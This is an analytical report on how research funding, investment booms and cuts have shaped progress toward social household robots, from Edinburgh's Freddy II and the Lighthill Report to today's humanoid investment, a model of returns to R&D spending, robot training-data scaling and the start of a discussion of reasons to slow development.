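Donald Michie, who had worked with the code-breakers at Bletchley Park, started a small research group in an Edinburgh flat in 1963. He persuaded Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins to join him from Cambridge (Howe, 2007, *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*). In 1966 the Science Research Council, a public funding body, funded their new department with a large grant, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). Michie wanted to find principles for building intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to understand the human mind.

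According to the University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories* page, the robot group first considered simulating the world but decided that it would be easier to put a robot in the real one. By 1973 they had Freddy II, which used a camera to find wooden parts in a heap and assembled them into toy models. When one part hid another, it rearranged the heap until it could identify them. Freddy had no social abilities, but it had to handle objects that nobody had laid out neatly, which is still difficult for today's household robots.

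By then the founders had fallen out, and Gregory left in 1970. The Science Research Council heard about the quarrels and asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the whole field. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered this apparently independent review in advance. Lighthill worked on it for 39 days and charged £491.40.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey and several replies. Lighthill approved of research on automation and on computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of a third category, "Building Robots", whose main justification was that it would connect the other two. Existing robots worked in tiny worlds, such as a table top with coloured blocks, and needed a lot of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart. He saw almost no hope that their hand-eye coordination would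 approach human levels.

His general explanation was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows so fast that better computers hardly help. A program that tried every order of ten actions would have to check about 3.6 million orders, and with fifteen actions it would have to check about 1.3 trillion. Programs avoided this only when their designers supplied a lot of human knowledge about one narrow problem.

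Researchers had also promised too much. Lighthill reports that in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence might be possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that Michie defended the Edinburgh work and argued for more funding, but British academics lost confidence in AI for about a decade. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex, and the university moved Michie's work into a separate unit. Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues say how much money Edinburgh lost. The nearest measure is the number of academic staff in its AI department, which had fallen to four by 1979.

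The cuts did more damage to jobs than to knowledge. Members of the Freddy team later developed RAPT, a language for telling a robot what to do with objects instead of how to move each joint. In 1979 Richard Power published a program in which two simulated robots talked to each other to reach a shared goal, probably the closest that early Edinburgh work came to social ability. Others in the department developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme. Howe records that Alvey money helped his department grow from four academic staff to fifteen, with robotics as one of its four main areas. One of Longuet-Higgins's doctoral students, Geoffrey Hinton, later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models.

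Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because it let the university sideline Michie. That claim is hard to reconcile with a department of four people. Agar notes that two other reviewers recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities in the same year.

The cut damaged British robotics, but it probably had little effect on when a household robot could be built. Freddy II was one of the best robots of its day, but it was still decades of work away from carrying a cup through a family's kitchen, and groups at Stanford and MIT were working on similar problems. Lighthill was right that robots would not approach human abilities soon, but he was a poor guide to the longer term. He called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and thought recognising handwriting was completely out of reach, and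 machines now do both. A funder who had applied his judgement of the 1970s to the whole idea would have made a serious mistake.

### A billion euros for robot companions

The European Commission's flagship contest offered far more money than Michie ever had. Abbott reports in *Brain Project, Robot Companions among Finalists in Billion-Euro Technology Contest* that the Commission received 21 eligible applications and gave six finalists €1.5 million each for a one-year feasibility study. The two winners could expect €1 billion each over ten years. According to Robohub's *Robot Companions* (2012), the Commission would pay only half of that sum, and each consortium had to raise the rest from national agencies, industry or elsewhere.

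One finalist was Robot Companions for Citizens, led by Paolo Dario in Pisa. Its members promised soft-bodied machines that would notice and respond to people's needs. Their guiding image was a robot dancing partner, which the summary in CORDIS, the Commission's research database, describes as able to dance with a person in a range of styles. The manifesto of Robot Companions for Citizens (2012) lists separate robots for health, exploration and work, as well as wearable robots, all of which would later merge into a "Universal Companion". It dates the start of this new wave of robotics to around 2020.

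CORDIS's *Flagships of Science* records that on 28 January 2013 the Commission chose projects on graphene and the human brain. EPoSS's *Winner projects of the Future and Emerging Technologies (FET) Flagships initiative* lists the robot project among the four that lost. Dario had told Abbott that the consortium would find another way to continue, and it did, on a much smaller scale. FLAG-ERA's *RoboCom++* (2016) lists the successor project's funding as €2,825,012 over three years, or about €0.94 million a year, whereas the flagship would have had about €100 million a year. Nine of the researchers named in the 2012 manifesto reappear among the successor's 24 listed partners, so losing the bid did not break up the group.

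The target date did move. *Robot Companions for Citizens ++* (Dario, 2016) argued for a new flagship to develop the companion robots "of the year 2030". A later bid, the Robotics Flagship, reached the second stage of another contest but was placed on the reserve list, according to U-Today's *FET Flagship*. The European Commission then decided midway through the selection not to launch any more flagships under its next research programme, according to Chemistry World's *European commission to scrap €1 billion research flagships*.

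We can't conclude that Europe delayed companion robots by ten years when it refused to fund the consortium. The consortium had a plan but no working robot, and the plan relied heavily on ideas from biology. Most of the research would have gone into new materials, bodies that handle some control mechanically (as a springy leg does when it absorbs a bump without any calculation), simple control principles copied from animals, and "sentience", the manifesto's term for combining perception, thought and action. One aim was to reduce the computing a robot needs, but the largest gains in machines' social judgement later came from training very large models with enormous amounts of computing.

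The lost research on robot bodies may have mattered more. A robot dance partner has to sense a person's weight and timing and respond without hurting them, and today's robots are weak at this. If the flagship had produced cheap, soft arms with a good sense of touch, engineers could now be combining them with language models. But it might instead have produced many papers and no usable arm.

The closest comparison is the Human Brain Project, which did win a flagship grant and set out to simulate the brain on a supercomputer. It ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a whole human brain, though it produced useful research tools and brain maps. This is a reason not to assume that a flagship grant would have delivered what the manifesto promised, but it doesn't show that the robot project would have failed too.

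Japan has since funded a similar effort with a longer deadline. The government launched its Moonshot programme with about ¥100 billion for several fields, and one of the programme's goals is to have robots that learn for themselves and live alongside people by 2050. Projects can run for up to ten years, with outside reviews along the way, so the government can stop weak projects without abandoning the goal. The interim target for 2030 is a robot that behaves well with people under certain conditions and that more than 90% of people feel comfortable with. That is much easier than the household target, because people can feel comfortable with a robot that does very little. But it gives funders something to check after ten years, which the 2012 manifesto did not. The programme shows one way to organise steady support, but how much that support achieves won't be clear before 2030.

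### Robots that companies sold

Private investors were enthusiastic about social robots in the mid-2010s. Robohub's *2016 will be a pivotal year for social robots* (2015) reported that Pepper was selling 1,000 units a month and that Jibo had raised more than $60 million, partly through crowdfunding. Less than three years later, Arab News' *Robots are getting more social. Are humans ready?* (2018) described Jibo and Kuri, a wheeled home robot with a camera behind its eyes, as early failures.

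| Robot | Price | What its makers promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo | $749 planned, almost $900 in 2018 | More than 7,500 deliveries in spring 2016 | Reached ordinary buyers in late 2017; much of the staff reportedly laid off in June 2018 |
| Kuri | $699 | A roving "nanny" that takes pictures and video | Production ended in July 2018 |
| Pepper | $1,600 plus $200 a month | A humanoid that talks and reads emotions | Production stopped in 2020, after about 27,000 robots |
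| Moxie | $799 | A companion that helps children practise social skills | Its maker, Embodied, announced its closure in December 2024 after a funding round failed |

A shortage of money does not explain Pepper's failure well, because its backers were SoftBank, Alibaba and Foxconn, three of the largest technology companies in Asia. At 1,000 a month from mid-2015 to mid-2020, SoftBank would have sold about 60,000 Peppers, more than twice as many as it made. Over three years, a household would have paid $8,800, including the monthly charge, for a robot that long-term users found could handle only single questions and answers. Kuri's maker also belonged to a rich engineering group, Bosch, which could have kept it going.

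Jibo ran out of money only after its robot had reached the market and disappointed buyers. The robot could turn its screen towards whoever was speaking, tell jokes and dance, but Vic Singh, an investor in robotics start-ups, told Arab News that it was a "really cool device" without much utility. Its main competitors were smart speakers from Amazon, Apple and Google, which cost a fraction of the price and ran on better AI. Boris Sofman, the head of the robot maker Anki, said nobody could sell a robot for $800 or $1,000 that could do less than Amazon's Alexa. Anki priced its own palm-sized robot, Vector, at $249, but the company still closed in 2019 when it couldn't raise more money.

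Jibo lost its backers before the technology it needed was ready. More money might have kept its servers running for a few more years, but it would not have given Jibo the language models of 2023 unless its investors had been willing to pay for research far outside a small robot company's business.

Moxie is harder to classify. Its maker, Embodied, added language models to a robot with an expressive face, which let children talk with it much more freely than Jibo's owners could with theirs. Then an investor withdrew, and Embodied closed. Because the robot relied on the company's online services, parents had to explain to children that their companion might stop talking. Here a lack of money does seem to have stopped something that worked, at least as a conversational toy. But investors had seen its sales and decided not to fund more, and a robot that sits on a table and talks to one child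 was still far from the household target.

These short booms mostly funded products built on existing technology. Companies learned something about what people want from a robot, but much of the technical knowledge was in private software that could be lost if the company closed. Embodied released software that let technically skilled owners run Moxie from their own computers, which was generous but unusual. At Edinburgh, by contrast, published papers and programming languages remained useful after most of the staff had left.

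### The case for decades of steady funding

Brooks partly blames a lack of funding for the slow progress of robots that physically help elderly people. When he made his 2018 prediction about these robots, he expected the growing shortage of care workers to lead funders to pay for the necessary basic research. In mid-2026 he said he had been "way too optimistic" about this. He expects most people now aged 40 to 65 to have no care workers at the end of their lives.

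His change of mind gives a rough idea of how much he thinks money matters. He thought 2028 was the earliest possible date with the research, and he expects a much later date without it. But he never said how likely 2028 was if the money came. A shortage of research money could explain the lack of any reliable demonstration, but robot hands may also have turned out to be harder than he expected, and too hard to solve in eight years at any plausible level of funding.

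His argument for steady funding has a better-documented example. Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes how researchers developed robots that could make maps. Small measurement errors add up as a robot moves, so it gradually loses track of its position. In March 1985 Brooks presented a way to correct these errors at a conference in St Louis, and found that Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond from Toulouse had independently invented the same method. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it works out how far its estimate has drifted and corrects the positions it recorded in between.

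Neither group handled the geometry well. Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman published a much better method in 1986, and hundreds of people spent the next twenty years making it practical. Mapping from camera images took longer. It now works at large scale because graphics chips became cheap after demand for deep learning drove their development. Drones, farm robots and Brooks's own warehouse robots all depend on this kind of mapping.

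An investor who wanted a product within five years would have had no reason to pay for this work in 1985, and a funder who reviewed it in 1995 might have called it a disappointment. This is a good argument for patience but weaker evidence that patient funding usually works, because Brooks chose a field that succeeded. Other fields may have produced little after thirty years of steady support, and people rarely write about those. Brooks also has an interest in research funding, because he is a former academic and his company depends on research results.

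Bartneck makes the same case for patience. He says his own grant applications, and those he reviews, promise far more than anybody can know, because realistic proposals don't get funded. He expects none of his research to affect New Zealand, where he works, for twenty years. If he is right, the grant system tends to cause funding cuts. Researchers have to promise quick results to get money, the results don't come, and funding is cut after somebody like Lighthill compares what was promised with what was achieved.

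Bartneck thinks today's plan to put language models into robot bodies only looks close to success, as Mabel did in 1966, and that a real Mabel will take another hundred years. The comparison is unfair to current systems, because Mabel was a puppet, while the best models now pass most episodes in a simulated home without a human controlling them. His warning applies better to robots whose makers still rely on remote operators.

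### What would have happened with the money

We can't observe how any of these cases would have gone with different funding and everything else the same. For example, we can't see what would have happened if Michie had kept his grants in the 1970s, or what Dario's consortium would have built if it had received its billion euros in 2013.

Simply comparing well-funded and badly funded projects would be misleading, because funders tend to drop the projects they expect to fail. Suppose investors back ten robot companies, of which five would succeed with another five years of money and five would fail anyway. The investors can judge this fairly well but not perfectly, so they drop one of the promising companies and four of the hopeless ones. All five close and blame a lack of money. Only one is right, so a historian who believed them all would overstate the damage by a factor of five. If the investors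 had chosen five companies at random, about half of those that closed would have succeeded with more money. Nobody knows whether the share for social robots is closer to a fifth or a half.

Several causes also changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. At Edinburgh, the loss of confidence came with a bitter quarrel and a reorganisation. Jibo faced competition from Amazon's speakers while its investors were having doubts. Even comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of Lighthill's report, since Howe says it also reduced confidence in AI in the United States, though less than in Britain.

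The largest problem is that funding for social robots didn't pay for the biggest recent gain in robots' social abilities. That gain came from large language models, which developers built with money from customers and investors to answer questions, write text and produce software. These models also turned out to be good at much of the social judgement a household robot needs, and their scores in simulated homes have risen quickly.

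By 2019, Jibo and Kuri had failed, Europe had rejected its robot flagship, and Pepper was close to the end of its production. A forecaster with a complete record of spending on social robots would probably have predicted slow progress in conversation for the next decade. That forecast would have been badly wrong, because the spending that mattered was outside social robotics. Robohub did better in 2015, when it described the first social robots as transitional devices that would benefit from constant advances in machine learning elsewhere. But it expected those advances to reach personal devices soon, and most of the companies it listed could not last until they did.

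Spillovers of this kind make it hard to calculate how much each pound spent on social robots improves them. If a robot maker spends £10 million in the year when a much better language model appears, its robots will improve greatly, but the £10 million may have contributed little. A government could also cut all its grants for social robotics while machines continued to get better at conversation. Such a cut would therefore affect only part of what Ana's forecast depends on. A collapse in investment across the AI industry would be much more serious, because it would also slow the improvement in social judgement.

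Spillovers have helped some parts of the robot more than others. Chatbot developers have good commercial reasons to improve conversation, memory and reasoning about what people want, but little reason to pay for skin that senses pressure, safe ways to hand a hot drink to a frail person, or trials in which a robot lives with a family for a month. Makers of warehouse and factory humanoids will pay for some of the work on hands, but much less of the work on contact with children and elderly people. Extra money for social robots would probably bring the household target closer if it went to these neglected problems, and would make much less difference if it went to another robot head that holds conversations.

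## Estimating how money moves the date

To estimate how much sooner the household robot would arrive with extra money, a forecaster has to find out what funders already spend, decide how quickly the returns fall as spending rises, and exclude the work that more money can't speed up. The first step is difficult because the published totals count very different things.

### What funders spend now

Investment in humanoid robots rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, although State of AI, a yearly review of the industry, had predicted that it would trail off. The robot maker Figure alone raised more than $1 billion in a single round. *China leads global humanoid robot investment race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) cites the data firm Tracxn's count of another $4.39 billion in the first half of 2026. If the second half matches the first, the 2026 total will be about $8.8 billion,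 about six times the 2024 total.

Other counts are much higher. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) puts financing for Chinese "embodied AI" companies at $13.8 billion in the same six months, three times Tracxn's figure for the whole world. Embodied AI is a broader category that includes any robot that uses AI to perceive and act. For robotics of every kind, PitchBook's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about $27.6 billion, while F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) gives $20.4 billion for the United States, Europe and Israel. A forecaster can use any of these series as a baseline, as long as they use the same one throughout. Comparing Tracxn's total for 2025 with Yicai's for 2026 would show a huge increase, mostly because the two define the category differently.

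Government money is harder to add up because states support robots in different ways. China's main research programme for intelligent robots had a budget of only about $45 million when the government updated it in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But the Chinese state also buys shares in robot makers. Yicai reports that a national AI fund has invested in at least two of them, and that investors backed by local governments have put in money too.

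Korea has raised its spending fastest. A January 2024 plan set aside 180 billion won for robots of all kinds until 2028. *Korea to spend $1.66 bil. won through 2030 on full-stack humanoid development* (Korea Times, 2026) describes a new plan worth 2.3 trillion won ($1.66 billion) through 2030 for humanoids alone, starting with a proposed 600 billion won in 2027. *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억* (김, 2026) reports that the government also wants to raise its budget for "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) from 900 billion to 3.1 trillion won in 2027. The humanoid and physical AI budgets may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

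Japan plans to give up to one trillion yen (about $6.1 billion) over five years to a group of companies, including SoftBank and Sony, that will build an AI model mainly for robots and other machines (Khaleej Times, *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots by 2040*, 2026). The first year's share is 387.3 billion yen, and the rest depends on progress (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, 2026). This funding is separate from Japan's Moonshot programme and much larger.

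Most US public funding for robotics is military. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year and another $53.6 billion for 2027, according to Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026). The National Science Foundation asked for about $70 million in 2024 for robotics research, which covers homes and hospitals. The Pentagon's 2026 request was almost two hundred times as large, but little of it will go toward social abilities such as keeping a secret.

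### Separating factory money from social money

None of these totals shows how much goes to social ability, but the stated purposes suggest the share is small. Korea's humanoid plan targets ten major industries. The government wants to support 500 AI factories by 2030 (Chen, *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI*, 2026), and its 2027 budget includes 172.8 billion won for trials at small manufacturers. Private investors have similar priorities. When the British company Humanoid raised $152 million in July 2026, it named logistics, manufacturing and retail as its markets (PYMNTS, *Humanoid Raises $152 Million to Expand Robotics Company*, 2026).

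Some factory money still helps, because the Korean plan supports motors, hands and sensors that a household robot also needs. In November 2026 a state institute in Korea opened a "data factory" where people steer 12 humanoids by remote control to record training data. Qazinform's *K-Moonshot* (2026) lists taking food from a refrigerator, handling laundry and tidying a sofa among the tasks. These are all chores, and the robots don't practise social tasks such as responding when two people disagree.

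A few companies do spend money on companionship itself. According to Read's *Rising Demand for Caregiving and Emotional Support*, UBTech's U1 has silicone skin and a language model meant to recognise emotions, and UBTech is aiming it at families. Even so, a good part of the U1's budget must go to making it look human, which the household target doesn't require.

Forecasts of market size can't fill the gap, because they only estimate future sales and come from firms that profit from interest in the market. Read's figure comes from the research firm TrendForce, which expects humanoid companions to be a $1.1 billion market by 2030. Grand View Research sells a report on humanoids, and TechCentral calculated that the latest edition implies sales of about $15.3 billion in 2030. That is nearly four times the previous edition's forecast for that year, and changes in method explain only some of the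 difference. The largest use named in the report also changed, from personal assistance and caregiving to manufacturing.

The long-range forecasts vary even more. Citigroup expects a humanoid market of $7 trillion by 2050, whereas Roland Berger, a consultancy, puts the long-run market for robots in general at up to $4 trillion, as Darik News reports. They differ too much to be of much use in estimating this year's research budget. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry and would gain from optimism, says mass adoption in private homes will not happen in the near or medium term.

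In November 2025, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. According to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025), the Commission was concerned that more than 150 companies were making remarkably similar robots, which could flood the market and squeeze out real research. The warning is fairly good evidence because the Commission has no obvious reason to talk down an industry that the government has chosen as a source of growth. This duplication also means diminishing returns, since the country pays for the same solution 150 times if 150 teams solve the same walking problem.

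### Why double the money buys less than double the progress

Economists have a standard way to describe this. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, wrote the production of new ideas as

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many new ideas. If λ is 0.5, they have only about 1.4 times as many, because 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41. Jones expected λ to be below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. The other exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make further work easier and negative if people have already found the easy things.

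Forecasters can easily confuse the two exponents. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because this figure compares different decades, it mainly shows that the problems became harder. λ could still be close to 1, so the figure doesn't prove that extra researchers achieve little, although people sometimes quote it as proof. For the household robot, growing difficulty is a reason to expect more remaining work, but it doesn't show how much a larger budget would speed up that work.

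λ is probably lower for money than for people, because a bigger budget also pushes up salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, and that estimates that ignore this could overstate the spending's effect by 30 to 50%. Robotics salaries should rise in the same way if funding grows sixfold in two years while universities train about as many specialists in robot touch as before.

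Direct estimates of λ vary widely. *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio* (Kortum, 1993) cites studies in which a 1% rise in a firm's research spending was associated with a 0.1% to 0.6% rise in its patents. Patent counts are a poor measure of progress because they give a new kind of hand the same weight as a slightly better screw. λ could be higher for a whole field than for a single firm, because one firm's spending can help its competitors, or lower, because firms may duplicate each other's work. None of this evidence is about household robots. A middle value of 0.5 is reasonable, but forecasters should also try 0.25 and 0.75.

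### A formula for the years left

The returns exponent can be combined with the serial steps, which are work that must happen in sequence and that money can't much shorten. The household trial contains one such step, since a 30-day stay takes 30 days at any budget. Developers will also need earlier trials, time to study what went wrong, and further trials of the redesigned robot. The formula is

years left = F + W / m^λ

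F is the length of the serial steps in years. W is the number of years the rest of the work would take at present funding. The funding multiple m is 1 at present funding, 2 if funding doubles and 0.5 if it halves. Research output per year is proportional to m^λ, so the rest of the work takes W / m^λ years.

This example uses the invented inputs F = 5, W = 15 and λ = 0.5. At present funding, the robot is 5 + 15 = 20 years away. Doubling the funding shrinks the 15 years of work to 15 / 1.41 = 10.6, for a total of 15.6 years. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets and the lower and higher values of λ.

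| Funding | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 22.8 years | 26.2 years | 30.2 years |
| Present | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Double | 17.6 years | 15.6 years | 13.9 years |
| Ten times | 13.4 years | 9.7 years | 7.7 years |

With λ at 0.5, halving the budget delays the date by 6.2 years, while doubling it brings the date forward by 4.4. Avoiding a cut therefore matters more for an early date than securing a proportional increase. No budget, however large, brings the total below five years. The choice of λ matters about as much as the budget, because doubling the funding with λ at 0.75 gives nearly the same date as multiplying it by ten with λ at 0.25.

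These inputs put the laboratory demonstration in 2046, ten years later than Ana expects. To match her date of 2036, she can halve both F and W, which halves every number in the table. At λ = 0.5, doubling the funding would then give 2034, multiplying it by ten would give 2031, and halving it would give 2039.

Funding rarely stays doubled until the work is finished. If it doubles for three years and then returns to normal, researchers do 3 × 1.41 = 4.2 years' worth of work in those three years, so the robot arrives about 1.2 years sooner. The gain is about seven months with λ at 0.25 and about two years with λ at 0.75. If the extra money arrives while everyone is waiting for the results of a long trial, the gain could be close to zero.

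Steady funding produces more work than a boom followed by a cut, for the same money. Three years at double the present budget and three at half cost as much as six years at 1.25 times the present budget. Over those six years, the boom and cut produce 3 × 1.41 + 3 × 0.71 = 6.4 years' worth of work at the present rate, and the steady budget produces 6 × 1.12 = 6.7. The boom and cut therefore bring the date forward by 0.4 years, and steady funding brings it forward by 0.7. The real difference is probably larger, because this calculation leaves out the teams that break up and the software that disappears when companies such as Jibo's maker close.

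The value of m also depends on the year the estimate was made. A forecaster who estimated in 2024 that 15 years of work remained was assuming 2024 budgets. If the relevant funding has since grown sixfold, m is already 6 and the remaining work would take only about 6.1 years at the new rate. A forecaster who made the same estimate in late 2026 has already included that growth, so m is 1.

### Testing the formula on robot training data

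Training data is what money buys most directly. A company can pay people to steer robots by remote control, or to wear cameras and sensors while they work, and then count the hours of data recorded.

The number of hours of robot data has grown very quickly. For *DROID* (2024), Khazatsky, Pertsch, Nair and colleagues needed 50 people and a year to collect 350 hours of a robot arm handling objects in 564 scenes. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI announced in *GEN-0* that it had 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week. The second collection is nearly 800 times as large as the first, although its size is the company's own figure and the two used different methods. λ seems to be close to 1 for hours of data, because a firm can collect twice as many by hiring twice as many people and buying twice as much equipment.

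What an extra hour is worth is another matter. Several groups have found that failures fall with data roughly according to a power law, in which each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. Figure's robot failed 44% of its attempts at chores in unfamiliar homes. Suppose that failures are proportional to 1 / √data. To get them down to 10%, Figure would need (44 / 10)² ≈ 19 times as much data. If failures instead fall with the fourth root of the data, it would need about 375 times as much. (Both exponents are invented.)

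These steep requirements count toward W and do not change λ. A firm that has 100,000 hours of data, collects 100,000 more each year and needs 19 times its present stock will take 18 years. If it doubles its rate of collection, it will take nine, even though the robot learns less from each additional hour.

That holds only if the extra hours are as varied as the earlier ones. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times. Performance in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects. Adding demonstrations for the same environment or object made hardly any difference once there were enough. With well-chosen variety, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about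 90% of the time at two simple tasks in new places. So λ may be near 1 when the budget pays for recording in new homes, but it is much lower when the budget pays for more hours in the same mock kitchen.

Companies already price this difference. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, runs a cleaning service whose cleaners wear sensors. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the first three-hour visit is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour because a second recording of the same home is worth less. Its rival Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid. These are the prices customers pay. Each firm keeps secret what it pays for an hour of usable data, so any estimate of the total cost has to start from an assumption.

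### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks the field needs far more data than it has. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model. Someone reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would read about 126 million words a year, or roughly 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. If robots need a comparable amount of experience, they need about 880 million hours. Generalist AI has 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, and collecting the rest at 10,000 hours a week would take nearly 1,700 years.

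More money could close the gap much sooner. Ten thousand robots that each recorded 20 hours a day would produce 73 million hours a year and close it in about 12 years. A humanoid from a large Chinese maker costs around $50,000, so the fleet would cost about $500 million. If each hour of operation cost $20 (an invented figure), the running cost would be about $1.5 billion a year. China's embodied AI companies raised nine times that annual running cost in six months. Korea's data factory has only 12 robots, which would record about 24,000 hours a year if they worked normal office hours.

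*Humanoid robots are coming* reports a Californian robotics executive's claim that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube gathers video. That seems too optimistic. On the often-quoted figure of 500 hours of uploads a minute, people add about 720,000 hours of video to YouTube a day, three times what the robots could record if they never stopped. The claim could still be right if it counts several cameras and touch sensors on each robot.

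One objection to Goldberg is that an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of robot experience. Developers can also build a robot around a model that has already learned from text and pictures what a cup is for. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reported that once the training data covered roughly 100 homes, its robot did about as well in new homes as one trained in those same homes. Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots, and most of the training examples came from other robots, the web and other sources. The tasks were tidying and cleaning, and many attempts were imperfect, but the result is difficult to reconcile with a need for 880 million hours.

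Simulation is another possible shortcut, since a computer can run years of practice in a day. It works well for acrobatics but less well for homes. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at the chip maker Nvidia, compares the results to a blindfolded gymnast, who performs a routine perfectly until a kerb or a small child is in the way. Developers now train "world models", which generate realistic scenes for robots to practise in, but these do badly on situations missing from their training data, so people still have to record those situations in the real world.

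Goldberg proposes making robots useful with conventional engineering first, then selling them and letting them collect data while they work. He co-founded a company that sells package-sorting robots on this principle, so he has an interest in the approach, but he also knows from experience that it can work. It is harder to start with household robots. According to the research firm Counterpoint, more than 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, and robots that dance on stage collect little data about working in a kitchen.

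Counting hours probably understates the gap for social ability. A recording of a cleaner shows how hands move and where cups go, but rarely how a helper regained a family's trust after an embarrassing mistake. Such an episode might happen once a month and take weeks to play out. Money can pay for more homes but can't make these episodes play out faster, so that part of the work belongs in F.

### Where the formula breaks down

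W is meaningful only if developers know roughly what work remains. If the robot depends on an idea that nobody has had, such as a new way to learn from touch, extra money buys more attempts to find it. Suppose 20 teams try independent approaches and each has a 2% chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. With 40 independent teams, it would be 55%. If the 20 new teams copy the first 20, the chance stays close to 33%. For the same reason, 150 companies with similar robots are less reassuring than 150 companies trying independent approaches would be. Korea's plan to buy 1,080 humanoids for universities and state institutes may help more, because researchers with different interests will try different things with them.

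General AI can also do some of the remaining work without any robot funding. Language models improved robots' social judgement in this way, and the latest can control hardware they weren't designed for. When developers connected OpenAI's Astra to a robot arm, it taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose such progress removes half a year's worth of W every year. With F = 5, W = 15 and λ = 0.5, the wait at present robot funding falls from 20 years to 5 + 15 / 1.5 = 15. Doubling robot funding then reduces the wait to 5 + 15 / 1.91 = 12.8 years, so the extra money saves 2.2 years, half of what it would save without progress in general AI.

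AI that speeds up research itself has the same effect, but more strongly. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years there will be a robot that can assemble copies of itself. He has a company to promote, and assembling a robot is very different from living with a family. But if AI made all the research in W ten times as fast, the wait would fall to 6.5 years, including five years of serial steps, and doubling the budget would save only about five months. Money would then be better spent on starting the long home trials early than on more research. The formula also can't be used to estimate the effect of a pause, because setting m to zero gives an infinite wait, even though supporting technology would keep improving in the meantime.

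In the formula, m must measure only money for the work that the household target needs, because hype can raise total spending on humanoids while funding for that work falls. Suppose that 10% of spending on humanoids now goes to behavior around people, safe contact and home trials. A boom doubles total spending, but investors want factory robots and the share falls to 4%. The relevant funding is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of what it was, and the wait grows from 20 years to 21.8.

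## Choosing among ways to slow development

If a boom in factory robots drew money away from safe contact and home trials, it would delay the household robot by accident. Some people want governments or companies to delay socially capable machines on purpose. They mostly argue about chatbots and toys that people can already buy, and few discuss a robot that could meet the household target. A forecaster therefore has to work out which of their arguments and restrictions would apply to that robot.

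### Reasons for delay

Legislators have responded most strongly to harm to children. A California State Assembly committee paper describes toys that gave children explicit sexual advice or tips on where to find knives and matches at home, and the death of a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot. In a survey mentioned in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026), nearly a third of teenagers said that talking with an AI companion satisfied them at least as much as talking with friends. This suggests that some teenagers will rate a machine as highly as a friend even if it has no body and imperfect manners, though the survey doesn't show that they see their friends less.

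Adults can become dependent too. In the commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, the Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) say that a machine that is always patient and positive may change what people expect from each other and weaken their social skills. They doubt that a body necessarily makes this worse, because text and voice leave more to the imagination and most of today's robots still look and move very differently from people. They think a body mainly adds other risks, such as collisions and constant recording in private rooms.

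A household robot's personality and memory would probably run on a service that its maker controls. Nordqvist (2026), in *Could humanoid AI companions ever replace human partners?*, asks whether a provider could change a companion's behaviour in a software update, or charge a subscription for its most intimate functions. If a robot had learned that a widow feels low on Sunday evenings, its maker could choose that time to offer her a subscription.

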